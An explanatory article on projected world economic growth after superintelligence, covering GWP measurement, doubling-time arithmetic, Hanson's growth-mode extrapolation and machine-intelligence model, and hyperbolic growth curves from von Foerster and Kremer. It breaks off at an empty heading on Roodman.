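# How fast could the world economy grow after superintelligence? Growth-rate projections and the limits on output

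## Growth rates, doubling times and the supposed transition

Projections of growth after superintelligence are estimates of how fast the world economy would expand if artificial intelligence (AI) could do nearly all the work that people now do, which it cannot yet do. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task, but many of the projections assume only machines that work as well as people and cost no more. World output has doubled about once every 23 years since 1900. The projected doubling times are a few years, about one year or, in the most extreme case, a few weeks. Some projections extend a curve fitted to thousands of years of historical estimates. Others start from a model of production, or from how quickly a factory could build a copy of itself.

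### Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* describes as the total value added from producing goods and services. Counting only value added avoids double counting. If a baker buys flour for $1 and sells the bread for $3, the baker has added $2, and the $1 for flour is counted only under the miller. Because GWP is an amount per year, it differs from the world's stock of wealth.

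Adjusting for inflation removes changes in output that come only from changes in price. If a country bakes 100 loaves at $3 each one year and 100 loaves at $6 each the next, its output in dollars doubles but its real output stays the same. Statisticians measure the real change by valuing both years' loaves at the same prices. A whole economy has millions of products whose prices move in different directions, so the result depends on the weight each product gets. These weights matter a great deal once machines make some goods very cheap.

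Comparing countries also requires adjusting for price differences, because a dollar buys more in some places than in others. As Our World in Data explains, economists use a hypothetical currency, the international dollar, which buys the same quantity of goods everywhere. One international dollar at 2021 prices buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The long historical series in this currency combines three sources. World Bank figures cover the years from 1990, growth rates from the Maddison Project Database extend them back to 1820, and an older database by the economic historian Angus Maddison extends them to the year 1. The early numbers are reconstructions, and their uncertainty carries over to any projection that relies on them.

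### Annual rates, continuous rates and doubling times

An annual growth rate *g* of 3% means that output at the end of a year is 1.03 times its level at the start. Economists also use a continuous rate *r*, which describes growth at each instant. With this rate, output after *t* years is the starting level times e^(*rt*). The two rates are linked by 1 + *g* = e^*r*, or *r* = ln(1 + *g*).

The doubling time *T* follows directly. Output has doubled when e^(*rT*) = 2, so

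*T* = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.693 / *r*.

At ordinary growth rates, the choice between annual and continuous rates hardly matters, since an annual rate of 3% is a continuous rate of 2.96%. But a continuous rate of 100% multiplies output by 2.72 over a year and doubles it in a little over eight months, while an annual rate of 100% takes the full year to double it.

| Annual rate | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Output after one year, as a multiple |
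|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.96% | 23 years | 1.03 |
| 30% | 26% | 2.6 years | 1.3 |
| 100% | 69% | 1 year | 2 |
| 409,500% | 832% | 1 month | 4,096 |
| about 6.7 billion % | about 1,800% | 2 weeks | about 67 million |

The last row comes from 26 doublings in a year, which would make the economy 2^26, or 67,108,864, times larger. Percentages that large are hard to grasp, so writers on very fast growth prefer doubling times.

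### World growth since 1900

The website HumanProgress puts world output at $3.4 trillion in 1900 and more than $121 trillion in 2018, in international dollars at 2011 prices. Output thus rose 36-fold in 118 years, which is slightly more than five doublings, and grew by an average of 3.1% a year. HumanProgress also reports that output grew about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, a rate that doubles output in about 230 years, and 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1900.

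Growth has been uneven within the modern period. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, world GDP rose sixfold between 1950 and 1998, at 3.9% a year, the best performance on record. Even at that rate, output takes 18 years to double.

Current official figures sit close to the long average:

- In December 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, as The Business Times reported in *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*.
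- The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its October forecast, had 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).
- The World Bank (2026) gave lower numbers in June: 2.9% for 2025, 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027.

The forecasts date from different months of a year of war and high oil prices, but timing doesn't fully explain the gap between them, because there is also a gap for 2025. Weighting matters too. According to a note to the World Bank's tables, weights based on purchasing power give emerging and developing economies a greater share of world output than market exchange rates do. Those economies also grow faster. For 2026 the IMF expects growth of 3.7% from them and 2.1% from advanced economies, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. The IMF's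 world forecast of 3.1% implies that emerging and developing economies have about 60% of the weight. If they had 40%, the same two forecasts would give world growth of 2.7%. Half-point disagreements between official sources are therefore normal, and they are tiny compared with the differences at issue in the projections.

AI already affects these forecasts, mostly through spending. The IMF attributes its slight upgrade largely to investment in AI infrastructure, and the OECD expects productivity gains from AI of 0.2% to 0.6%. Neither body forecasts anything like the replacement of human labour.

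Longer forecasts have looked much the same. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports the most comprehensive expert survey he found on growth to 2100. The mean estimate was 2.1% a year per head, and all the experts thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them growth data for the twentieth century only, and had not mentioned advanced AI or asked about unlikely outcomes. Although the survey is decent evidence of what economists expect by default, it is poor evidence of what they would expect if machines could do human work.

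### What the transition would change

The transition here means the hypothesised point after which AI systems can do nearly all the work humans do, at competitive cost, or do it better. The definition includes cost because a machine that matches a surgeon but uses electricity costing ten times a surgeon's salary would replace few surgeons. It also includes physical work, because an AI system that excels at reasoning but cannot lay a pipe would leave a large part of the economy dependent on human workers. Some models go further and assume full automation, meaning that no task needed for production requires a human.

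The usual reason for expecting superintelligence to raise the growth rate, and not just make the world richer once, is that human labour is the one major input that money cannot quickly multiply. Take a workshop with ten tailors and ten sewing machines. The owner can spend the profits on an eleventh machine, but it will stand idle for most of the day. This is an example of diminishing returns to capital, which means that each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. Doubling the workshop's output takes twenty tailors, and a tailor takes about two decades to raise and train. Better sewing machines help, but people have to invent them, and inventors take even longer to train.

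For most of history, higher output slowly led to a larger population. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since 1900, output per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year.

A firm could use its profits to buy more AI workers as well as more machines, so new machines would not have to wait for human workers to run them. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, calls labour "accumulable" when reinvested output can increase its stock. If every important input is accumulable, the economy can use its output to expand all of them, and a fixed workforce no longer slows growth.

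The argument identifies one constraint on growth but does not show that removing it would leave no others. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list land, energy and capital as inputs that may be hard to accumulate quickly. It is also unclear how much work "nearly all" leaves for people. If the remaining human tasks are essential and slow, they could hold back the rest.

### Explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. The threshold is a round number and marks no natural boundary, but it is close to the 20–30% a year that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used to define "transformative AI". It is also about ten times the modern rate, which continues a pattern in the historical series Davidson uses, where annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

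Erdil and Besiroglu keep the 30% threshold but call growth explosive only when real GWP in a year exceeds 130% of its maximum in all earlier years. Comparing output with its earlier maximum excludes recoveries from disasters. After a war that halved output, an economy could grow by 30% for two years running and still be poorer than before. The pandemic had a similar but milder effect. In World Bank data, world output fell by 2.8% in 2020 and rose by 6.5% in 2021, but the 2021 level was only 3.5% above that of 2019.

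Their other requirement is that output means what statistical agencies measure, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. The agencies have to include new kinds of product and collect prices often enough. This ties the claim to a published number, so a forecast of explosive growth could turn out false. But growth measured this way may not match daily experience. If AI transformed medicine and science while measured GWP grew by 10% a year, that would not count as explosive growth.

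Neither definition requires the growth to last. Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year above the threshold, and one mechanism they consider is a burst of automation that raises output sharply and then fades. The doubling time during such a burst would be a poor guide to growth over the following decade.

### Three questions for every projection

A projection may concern robots, computing power, energy use or GWP, and these can grow at very different rates. Suppose robot-run industry makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. If relative prices do not change, total output grows by about 4% in the first year. Growth reaches 24% in the sixth year, because robot-run industry has by then become about a fifth of the economy. If robot-made goods become cheaper, as they probably would, their share rises more slowly. World output may therefore not start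 doubling every year until years after robot-run industry does, if it ever does.

Some growth projections assume that a statistical pattern will continue, and the choice of period can then determine the result. Davidson points out that extrapolating the last 150 years of growth per head in the leading economies gives about 2% a year until 2100, while naively extrapolating 10,000 years of world output gives 30% a year within a few decades. He gives some weight to both, relying more on the recent data for the near future, because they are better, and more on the longer series for distant dates. Other projections assume that a mechanism will stay constant, such as a savings rate or the time a machine takes to make another machine. A mechanism is easier to examine than a pattern, because one can ask whether each part of it would still work in an economy a hundred times larger.

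Exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world, so a projection without a stopping point is incomplete, though it may still be right about the years before growth stops. Whether an obstacle would stop growth depends on whether it limits the speed of growth or the level of output.

### Limits on speed and limits on level

A limit on level, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, caps how much the economy can produce per year, however long it takes to get there. A limit on speed restricts how quickly output can rise. If the fastest possible factory needs a year to make the equipment for a second one, and all production depends on such factories, output cannot double in a month, even with unlimited sunlight.

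A ceiling on output, often raised as an objection to fast growth, is a weaker objection than it looks because the same ceiling is compatible with very different growth rates. Suppose output can never exceed a thousand times today's level, which leaves about ten doublings. These would take about 235 years at 3% growth a year, 26 years at 30% a year, ten years if output doubled every year, and 20 weeks if it doubled every two weeks. Raising the ceiling to a million times today's output would add only ten more doublings.

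A ceiling on output slows growth as the economy approaches it. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of this, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Growth runs at 90% of its original rate when the economy is at a tenth of the ceiling, and at 50% when it is at half. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth would barely slow. Real constraints may be less smooth than this curve, and a shortage of one metal could slow growth earlier.

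Erdil and Besiroglu make the related objection that arguments from physical limits and scarce inputs don't establish convincingly how much acceleration those limits would still permit. For example, the total power that civilisation could ever collect limits the level of output rather than its growth rate. To rule out 30% growth over the next decade, a critic would need to estimate how fast people or machines can add power stations and explain why output could not grow faster than the power supply.

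Limits on output mean, however, that the fastest projected growth could last only briefly. Output that doubled every two weeks would grow by a factor of about 10^78 in ten years.

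## Hanson's growth modes: output doubling in weeks

The two-week doubling time comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the past two million years as a series of growth modes, or long periods when output grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. Farming took over from hunting, industry is taking over from farming, and by his estimate each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. The projection extends a fitted curve and doesn't rest on any theory of what machines can do, so the result depends on the data, the type of curve and the speedup Hanson assumes will happen again.

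### A history of output built from population

Hanson took most of his data from J. Bradford De Long, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. He used Maddison's figures for income per head from 1820 onward and inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 international dollars. De Long assumed this relation also held in earlier times, so slow population growth implied incomes near subsistence. For the year 1, he estimated a population of 170 million with an average income of $109, or a world output of $18.5 billion.

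Income per head hardly changes in the early part of the series. From 10,000 BC to 1500, output rises about 160-fold, mostly because population rises 106-fold. Hanson defends this by arguing that population tracked what humanity could produce while people lived near subsistence.

De Long also adjusted modern output for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he credited the modern economy with an additional fourfold rise in output per head, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. De Long published both versions, and Hanson used the adjusted one.

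Hanson changed only the oldest entries, which were based on a single source from 1960. He replaced them with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points.

### Two curves through the same points

His first curve is a sum of exponentials, in which output is the total of several terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing term starts out too small to notice. For example, a saver might have $1,000 in an account paying 1% a year and $1 in an account paying 10%. The total grows at about 1% a year for decades, but after 81 years the second account is larger, and the total's growth rate continues to rise toward 10%.

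A sum of four exponential terms fits the series with an average error of 1.8%. Their doubling times are 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Three of the terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

He therefore tried a second curve, a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, which lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

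*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

If the power *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A very large *a* makes output equal to whichever term is larger, so growth switches at once to the faster mode. An *a* close to 0 makes the transition very slow. Three terms are now enough, with an average error of 1.7%, and Hanson preferred this version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Output multiplied by | Speed-up over the previous mode |
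|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480 | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190 | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580 by 2000 | about 140 |

The multiples in the fourth column compare output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. To calculate the first speed-up, Hanson needed a growth mode that preceded hunting, and he used the evolution of animal brains. He estimated from fossil evidence that the largest brain size had doubled about every 34 million years for 550 million years. He acknowledged that this is not obviously growth in output.

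The fitted power is 2.4 for the change to farming, so that transition is sharp. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. The power is only 0.094 for the change to industry, and that transition is slow because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

That low power is also why industry could multiply output several hundred times before becoming the larger term in 2020. In the CES formula, the growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. With a power of 0.094, the weight on industry takes more than four centuries to rise from 10% to 90%. Growth would approach the 6.3-year doubling time, or 11.6% a year, at the end of this process, so that figure does not describe any period on record. When Hanson wrote, output in his series was doubling about every 15 years.

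### From 6.3 years to two weeks

The extrapolation takes two divisions. Farming doubled output every 909 years and industry, in the fit, every 6.3 years, so the speed-up was

909 / 6.3 ≈ 144.

If the next mode is faster than industry by the same ratio, its doubling time is

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 0.044 years ≈ 16 days.

If the next speed-up matches the larger one, the 246-fold jump from hunting to farming, output would double every 9 days. If it matches the speed-up from brain growth to hunting, output would double every 15 days. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it is no longer precise when the same calculation uses his other curve.

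| Curve | Past speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 246 (hunting to farming) | 9 days |
| CES | 152 (brains to hunting) | 15 days |
| CES | 144 (farming to industry) | 16 days |
| Sum | 267 (hunting to farming) | about 3 weeks |
| Sum | 148 (brains to hunting) | about 5 weeks |
| Sum | 15 (farming to the 58-year term) | 1 year |
| Sum | 3.9 (58-year term to industry) | 4 years |

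The two curves have the same number of free parameters, and the CES version's squared error is only 8.5% smaller, so the data give little reason to prefer nine days to four years.

The projected doubling time is especially sensitive to industry's doubling time, *T*<sub>i</sub>, which is both the starting point for the next mode and part of the ratio. If farming's doubling time is *T*<sub>f</sub>, the next mode's is *T*<sub>i</sub>² / *T*<sub>f</sub>, so doubling *T*<sub>i</sub> quadruples the result. With the 15 years that Hanson observed in his series, output would double every three months in the next mode. With the 23 years from official statistics since 1900, it would double every seven months. Either would be extraordinary growth, but the two-week projection depends on a *T*<sub>i</sub> of 6.3 years.

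Hanson's estimates of the next growth mode's doubling time changed as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message announcing an early version, gave a range from one month to four years. The figures in the tables come from the May 2000 revision. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days, possibly within the next century.

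The date of the next transition is even less certain than the speed. If industry lasted for only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the CES fit would put the transition in 1996 or 1976. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term after it becomes the largest gives 2067 or 2075, and a comparison with brain growth gives 2120.

To illustrate a transition, Hanson arbitrarily chose 2041 as the start and assumed a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. In 2040 the growth rate would be less than 0.4% above its usual value, too little for statisticians to detect. In 2041 it would be 6% above, for example 5.3% instead of 5%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The change looks sudden because the total includes a term that grows very fast but is at first too small to notice. Hanson also assumed that no physical limits would interfere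 with this growth.

### Bostrom's use of the figure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom repeated Hanson's numbers in the opening pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of superintelligent machines. He gave the three doubling times from the CES fit and said that output would double about every two weeks if another transition of similar size occurred. Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries* describes this rate as almost fantastical, but adds that today's growth would have looked equally so to someone in the seventeenth century. It also says that industrial society already doubles its output every 6.3 years, which it has never done. Such retellings make the extrapolation seem to start from an observed rate.

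According to Katja Grace's point-by-point summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), Bostrom used the figure to argue that history makes large changes in the growth rate plausible, and so makes it more plausible that human-level AI could bring unprecedented productivity. He also argued that, because it is hard to imagine slow human minds running an economy that doubles in weeks, a forecast of such growth is some evidence that machine intelligence is coming. Growth that fast would need machine minds, but that does not show that they will arrive or that the economy will then grow at that rate.

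### How much two transitions can support

Hanson treats each speed-up as a random draw from a fixed distribution. Even on that assumption, three draws are weak evidence about a fourth. The fourth has a one-in-two chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three, so the next doubling time would be as likely to fall outside the range of 9 to 16 days as inside it. The brain-growth ratio compares two different quantities, and removing it leaves two draws and lowers the chance to one in three.

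The next change might not be a speed-up. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that three changes in the same direction are not statistically significant. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row once in eight tries. Another reader quoted Hanson's own concession that growth might slow down now or after the next transition.

The data are poor, though some of the errors matter less than one would expect. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviews the available datasets and describes the approach behind all six candidates as educated guess-work. De Long remarked that the published estimates of early population are close together, but that this doesn't make them right. The big exception is around 5000 BC, almost exactly the date of Hanson's transition to farming, when one author's estimate is eight times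 as high as the rest.

Yet fairly large errors about prehistory change the projection little. If there were 100,000 people two million years ago instead of 10,000, population would have doubled about every 370,000 years before farming, the speed-up from hunting to farming would be about 410, and the shortest projected doubling time would fall from nine days to under six. A tenfold error in the data therefore changes the result by less than a factor of two, which is much less than choosing the other curve does. Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* raises a second objection as part of a wider argument about ancient data, which is that the numbers may be too weak to distinguish one growth pattern from another. This is plainly a problem for Hanson's hunting mode, because only a handful of points cover nearly two million years and many smooth curves would pass through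 them.

Hanson tested both curves himself by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the following century, in which output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES curve predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry around 2060. But its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost the same as in the fit to the full data, and Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. However, industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the curves could follow a transition already in the data, which is much easier than predicting the speed of a mode that has not begun.

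A harder test would be to predict industrial growth using only the change from hunting to farming. Output doubled every 909 years under farming, 246 times faster than under hunting. Another speedup of that size would have made output double every 3.7 years under industry, but even in the fastest half-century on record, doubling took 18 years.

Growth since 2000 has also been slower than the preferred fit implies. At the 2020 crossover, the growth rate should be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7% a year, and still rising. Official figures are near 3%. They leave out De Long's allowance for new goods, but that adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to his series. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend. The 6.3-year industrial doubling time therefore looks too short,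 and one even twice as long would lengthen the projected doubling time for the next growth mode from two weeks to two months.

Finally, nothing in the calculation explains why the speed-up should be about 150 again. Hanson suggested that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, and that it then starts in a small sector that outgrows the rest. As a possible example he pointed to science, where the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. This would explain why there is a threshold, but not the size of the jump beyond it. Grace adds that any account of the two past transitions must also explain why no such change happened at other times in history, and she knows of no cause that does this convincingly.

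### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* that he sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or in how much faster each one is than the last. He finds Hanson's figure reasonable as a best guess about what happens if they do.

Karnofsky's best guess is that growth accelerated more or less continuously, so he treats the growth modes as a fallback in case that reading of the data is wrong. Steady growth is recent under either account, which is a reply to people who demand exceptional proof for any forecast that breaks with it. He thinks the case for a future growth explosion would be a bit weaker if it relied on separate modes.

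Hanson's paper seems to be decent evidence that growth is not fixed at 3% a year, but very weak evidence for any particular doubling time in days. Hanson also considered a much slower version, in which the next mode doubles output every two years. Even if it lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in forty years.

### A mechanism, and a slower figure

Hanson had also modelled where faster growth would come from. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts with a standard production function in which output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital. Ordinary computers make workers more productive. But once computers are cheap enough, investors also buy machines that do a worker's whole job, so labour can be accumulated like capital.

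Steady growth in the model follows the formula

*g* = (*τ* + *hn* + *mc*) / (1 − *k* − *m*).

Here *τ* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the human population and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights *h*, *m* and *k* measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital, respectively. The denominator accounts for reinvestment, since more output pays for more capital, which raises output again.

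Hanson set *τ* to 1% and *n* to 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. Before machine intelligence, *h* is 0.25, *m* is 0.02 and *k* is 0.5. The numerator is then 2.07% and the denominator 0.48, so growth is 4.3% and output doubles every 16 years. When machines take over all the jobs, human labour's 0.25 moves to computers. The numerator rises to 10.4% and the denominator falls to 0.23, so growth becomes 45%, compounded continuously. Output then grows 57% a year and doubles every 18 months.

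That is a tenfold acceleration, compared with 140-fold or more in the growth-mode extrapolation. If computer prices stopped falling, the model's formula would give growth of 4.3% even after machines had replaced every worker, the same as before the change. Replacing labour raises growth in this model mainly because it ties a quarter of the economy to an input whose price falls exceptionally fast.

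Hanson found that the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27 if customers insist on human service for some things and people keep a weight of 0.05. It falls below six months if all the weights are 20% higher and general technology improves more slowly, to keep today's growth unchanged, because the denominator shrinks to under 0.08. Reaching two weeks with the original numerator would require a denominator of about 0.006. At that point, doubling all the labour, computers and capital would almost exactly double output, and a tiny change in any weight would greatly change the growth rate.

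In another version of Hanson's model, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed pace. Moving 0.009 of the weight from people to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If 0.01 is moved, there is no steady solution and growth keeps accelerating. He set this version aside to stay conservative.

He expected readers to find even 18 months hard to believe, so he cited his historical work, which then gave a median prediction that the economy would shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. World output had shown no such change by then, but a median leaves half the probability for later dates, and Hanson had stressed the large uncertainty. His claim to be conservative is also only partly right. The model leaves out accelerating technology, but it assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines and buildings are ready as soon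 as someone pays for them. Construction delays matter little when output doubles every 16 years, but if it doubles every 18 months, the economy would grow tenfold during the five years it can take to build a power station.

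## Curves that reach infinity: von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman

Hanson split history into periods of steady growth, but other writers have fitted a single curve to it, with a growth rate that rises as population or output gets larger. Such a curve is called hyperbolic, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted one to world population. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for it in 1993, and in 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy added random shocks and fitted the curve to world output. None of them expected population or output to become infinite. Both must depart from the curve before that date, so the open question is how fast they could grow before they do.

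### How a growth curve can reach infinity

The usual equation for hyperbolic growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*),

where *Y* is output, *t* is time and *a* is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. If *b* is 0, the growth rate stays at *a* and growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, a larger economy grows faster. With *b* = 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast.

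The solution is

*Y* = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *bg*<sub>0</sub>*t*)^(1/*b*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output today and *g*<sub>0</sub> is today's continuous growth rate. As *t* approaches 1/(*bg*<sub>0</sub>), the denominator shrinks to zero and output rises without limit.

Suppose growth is now 3% a year and *b* is 0.5. The curve then reaches infinity in 1/(0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and each later one takes 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years because their lengths shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

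| Doublings completed | Time since start | Time left until infinity | Output, as a multiple | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7 years | 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 19.5 years | 47.1 years | 2 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 33.3 years | 33.3 years | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 50 years | 16.7 years | 16 | 12% |
| 10 | 64.6 years | 2.1 years | 1,024 | 96% |
| 20 | 66.6 years | 24 days | about 1 million | about 3,070% |

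The curve looks unremarkable for a long time. Output doubles in the first 19.5 years, compared with an 80% rise under steady 3% growth. Growth reaches 30% a year only in year 60, when output is 100 times its starting level and the curve is less than seven years from reaching infinity.

Any positive *b* produces an end date, but the date depends heavily on *b*. Starting from 3% growth, output reaches infinity in 33 years if *b* is 1 and in 333 years if *b* is 0.1. To fit the curve to data, researchers plot the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the time left before the end date, and choose the end date that puts the points closest to a straight line.

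### Von Foerster: infinite population by November 2026

Von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population covering the period from about the year 1 to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. The three argued that humans are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards around it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their fitted curve as

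*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is population and *t* is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 makes *b* almost exactly 1, so the growth rate is nearly proportional to population and each doubling takes about half the time then remaining.

The .87 falls in mid-November, and the authors named Friday the 13th as doomsday. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out. The fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way.

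As evidence that the method was reliable, the three calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population data of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The margins shrank partly because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's were each about a quarter of the time then remaining.

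The date has now passed. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, 6.9 billion for 2000, 27 billion for 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVovermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

Writers disagree about when world population stopped following the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to soon after 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says that it was evident from the late 1970s. Alan MacEachern, a historian cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that population fell behind the forecast from about 1993. He also says that the curve had been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts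 in the 1970s and 1980s.

Most of this disagreement comes from confusing the growth rate with the level. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives a growth rate of 1.7% for 1968, so population was growing faster than the curve. The formula's rate reaches 2.1% around 1980 and keeps rising, whereas actual growth had been falling since 1968. But population was above the curve by then, and the curve took more than another decade to overtake it.

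The fit failed because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the population boom to better medicine, hygiene and food supply, which kept more children alive, rather than to parents deciding to have more. As fewer children died, families became smaller, especially where contraception spread and people moved to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* confirms that the hyperbola described past growth, but puts the peak at 2030.

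Output could stay on such a curve, at least for a time, after population had left it. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world GDP between the years 1 and 1973 rose in inverse proportion to the square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.5. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and output and found the same end date for each, 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret this date as an abrupt change to a new regime, and the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change had already begun. Their interpretation is hard to refute because they count a departure from the curve 80 years before the end date as support for it.

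### Kremer: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had only a loose argument for why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave a specific one, based on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer in the world can use the same plough design, for example, even though two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, ten times as many people produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

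His model has three steps:

1. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology produces more food from a fixed amount of land, and population grows until income per head is back at subsistence.
3. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1.

The second step can amplify the first. If population has a weight of two-thirds in production and land one-third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, summarises Kremer's empirical result as growth roughly proportional to population over the last million years.

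A rising growth rate in a single series of world data could have many causes, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the mechanism is right, the larger areas, which could support more people, should have developed faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

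The order matches Kremer's prediction and is better evidence for a causal link than a curve through world totals. But five land masses are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The comparison also doesn't measure *b*. It supports the claim that larger populations produce more technology, which could be true without growth rates rising in exact proportion to population.

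Von Foerster's forecast failed because Kremer's second step stopped holding once people had fewer children. The loop could start again only if something else, such as AI, took the place of additional people.

### Roodman: adding chance to the curve

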